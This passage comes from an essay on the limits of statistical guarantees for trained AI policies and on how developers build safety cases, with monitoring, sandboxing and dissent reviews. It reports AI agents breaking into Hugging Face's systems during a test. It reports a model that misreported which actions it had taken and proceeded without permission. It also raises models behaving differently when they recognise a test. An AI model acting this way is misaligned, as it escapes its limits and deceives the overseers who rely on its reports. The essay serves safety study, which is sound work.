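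A held-out test needs correct labels. Suppose judges mark 95% of a model's answers as correct but may be wrong about up to 30% of all the answers. The model's true success rate could then be as low as 65%, less the sampling margin. Testing ten times as many answers shrinks that margin from 1.5 points to 0.5 but doesn't reduce the 30 points of possible judging error. A developer needs a better judge to learn how often the judges are wrong, and there may not be one for a difficult chess position or a novel medical plan.

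This rejoinder applies only where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A dispatcher with a table of distances can test a beyond-human route planner on as many routes as the budget allows. But when people can neither check the answer nor wait for the outcome, a held-out test cannot make up for a vacuous lower bound, and the requirement for evidence is not met.

Tests can also miss problems that competent judges would recognise at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff used a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test prompts are a random sample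 of the situations that matter, and nobody can draw such a sample for a system that works for hours on open-ended tasks.

### Averages and rare disasters

A policy with a high guaranteed minimum on its average reward can still cause serious harm, because the theorems bound an average over prompts. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 on 99% of prompts and 0 on the other 1% averages 0.891, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 0.85 on every prompt. A developer who ranks policies by average reward would therefore pick the one that fails on 1% of prompts. That is a sensible choice if a score of 0 means a clumsy sentence, but if it means a lethal dosage, a policy answering a million prompts a day would produce 10,000 of them daily.

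With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with a floor of 0.85 on its average reward could still score 0 on up to 15% of prompts. To guarantee that this share is below one in a million, the floor must be above 0.999999. The number of comparisons needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so proving such a floor would take on the order of $10^{12}$ comparisons, even for a comparator with perfect coverage and a perfect score.

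Preference data make it difficult to give disasters a reward so low that even a rare one noticeably lowers the average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges who compare a harmless response with one whose reward is 10 lower pick the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. With a gap of 20, they do so about once in 500 million. In either case, a data set of 10,000 such comparisons would probably contain none in which the judge picked the worse response, so it could hardly distinguish a bad response from a catastrophic one.

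A cap on probability ratios limits losses as well as gains, and it protects better against rare disasters than the floor does. With a cap of 11, if the reference policy gives a disastrous response once in a million times, the trained policy can give it at most 11 times in a million.

Testing for rare failures also takes many prompts. To show with 99% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, a tester needs about 4.6 million prompts without a failure. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all of them and still fail more often in use.

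A coverage theorem proves neither safety nor impossibility. Results can be much better than the floor it guarantees, and a good average can still include disasters.

### How developers argue that a system is safe

Developers have begun to look for evidence in the form of safety cases, which other industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, on the view that developers should be able to explain why they think a system poses no unacceptable risk.

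OpenAI moved towards this in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". On 28 September it published guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity that nobody can fully predict.

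Under OpenAI's guidelines, agents and people review the training data for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and developers track whether models detect that they are being tested. Teams attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, to find weaknesses. A live monitor raises alerts, and training stops automatically if nobody responds in time. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model.

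The dissent report informally resembles pessimism. Its author looks for the worst account of the model that the evidence still allows, but has no formal list of possibilities to search and so isn't guaranteed to find it.

In September, ordinary tests led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. People who lack the model's skill can still judge these faults by comparing the model's account of its actions with the log. Parts of alignment may therefore stay testable even when judges can no longer assess a system's work.

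By November, OpenAI was relying mainly on containment during research. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. Containment supports a different kind of floor, since a system that cannot reach the internet cannot do certain kinds of damage, whatever its policy. That floor depends on the sandbox holding, and the July break-in showed that a sandbox can fail.

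OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, go further and propose common standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in Greek on 1 December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in alignment methods grew. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. On that view, a proof that a system's average reward is high would not be enough. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce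 the limits.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that set out threat models, evidence and countermeasures. The company can change the underlying policy at any time, thezvi adds, so readers mostly have to trust Anthropic.

There is no sign that any developer relies on coverage guarantees for assurance. The measures that 卜 and The Indian Express describe do not include one, and a company with a useful guarantee about its models' behaviour would have less need for sandboxes. A developer may use coverage arguments internally, but they would contribute little at present, because the numerical floors are vacuous for large networks and the theorems do not apply to the reinforcement learning runs that worry OpenAI.

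### What could raise the floor

The most direct way to raise a floor is to collect judgements of the stronger model's own responses. For a policy with a coefficient of $10^6$, a guarantee within 0.1 based on the original data takes about $10^8$ comparisons, ignoring constants. If judges rate the trained model's responses on a scale from 0 to 1, about 230 ratings are enough for a margin of 0.1 at 99% confidence. Far fewer are needed because responses sampled from the policy cover it perfectly.

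Those 230 ratings support guarantees only about what the judges can assess, so improving the judging is more valuable than collecting more ratings. Judges could look at outcomes instead of proposals, as Silver and Sutton recommend. They could also check properties that are easier to verify than the work itself, such as whether the model reported its actions truthfully. Observing outcomes requires letting the system act, so for dangerous tasks a developer would want to do it on a small scale and under strong containment.

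A developer can also raise the floor without new judgements by justifying stronger assumptions about the reward, like the one that extended a guarantee to the unseen answer with both a source and an example. Such an assumption is hard to justify where nobody can check it, but a developer could test it on problems at the edge of human ability. They could fit a reward model to judgements of easy problems, apply it to harder ones that experts can still check at great expense, and measure how much its accuracy drops. If accuracy held up across several levels of difficulty, that would be evidence, though not proof, that it would hold up at the next. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest caution, since students recovered only around a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict preferences.

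The size of each step matters for both methods. A system slightly beyond its judges differs little from systems they have already assessed, so less extrapolation is needed and mistakes are easier to notice. Altman and Brockman's proposal to raise the limits only as confidence grows would keep the steps small, if developers collect new evidence at each one. Small steps do not remove the judges' own errors, which can accumulate if each round of training starts from a model that the previous round trained to please them.
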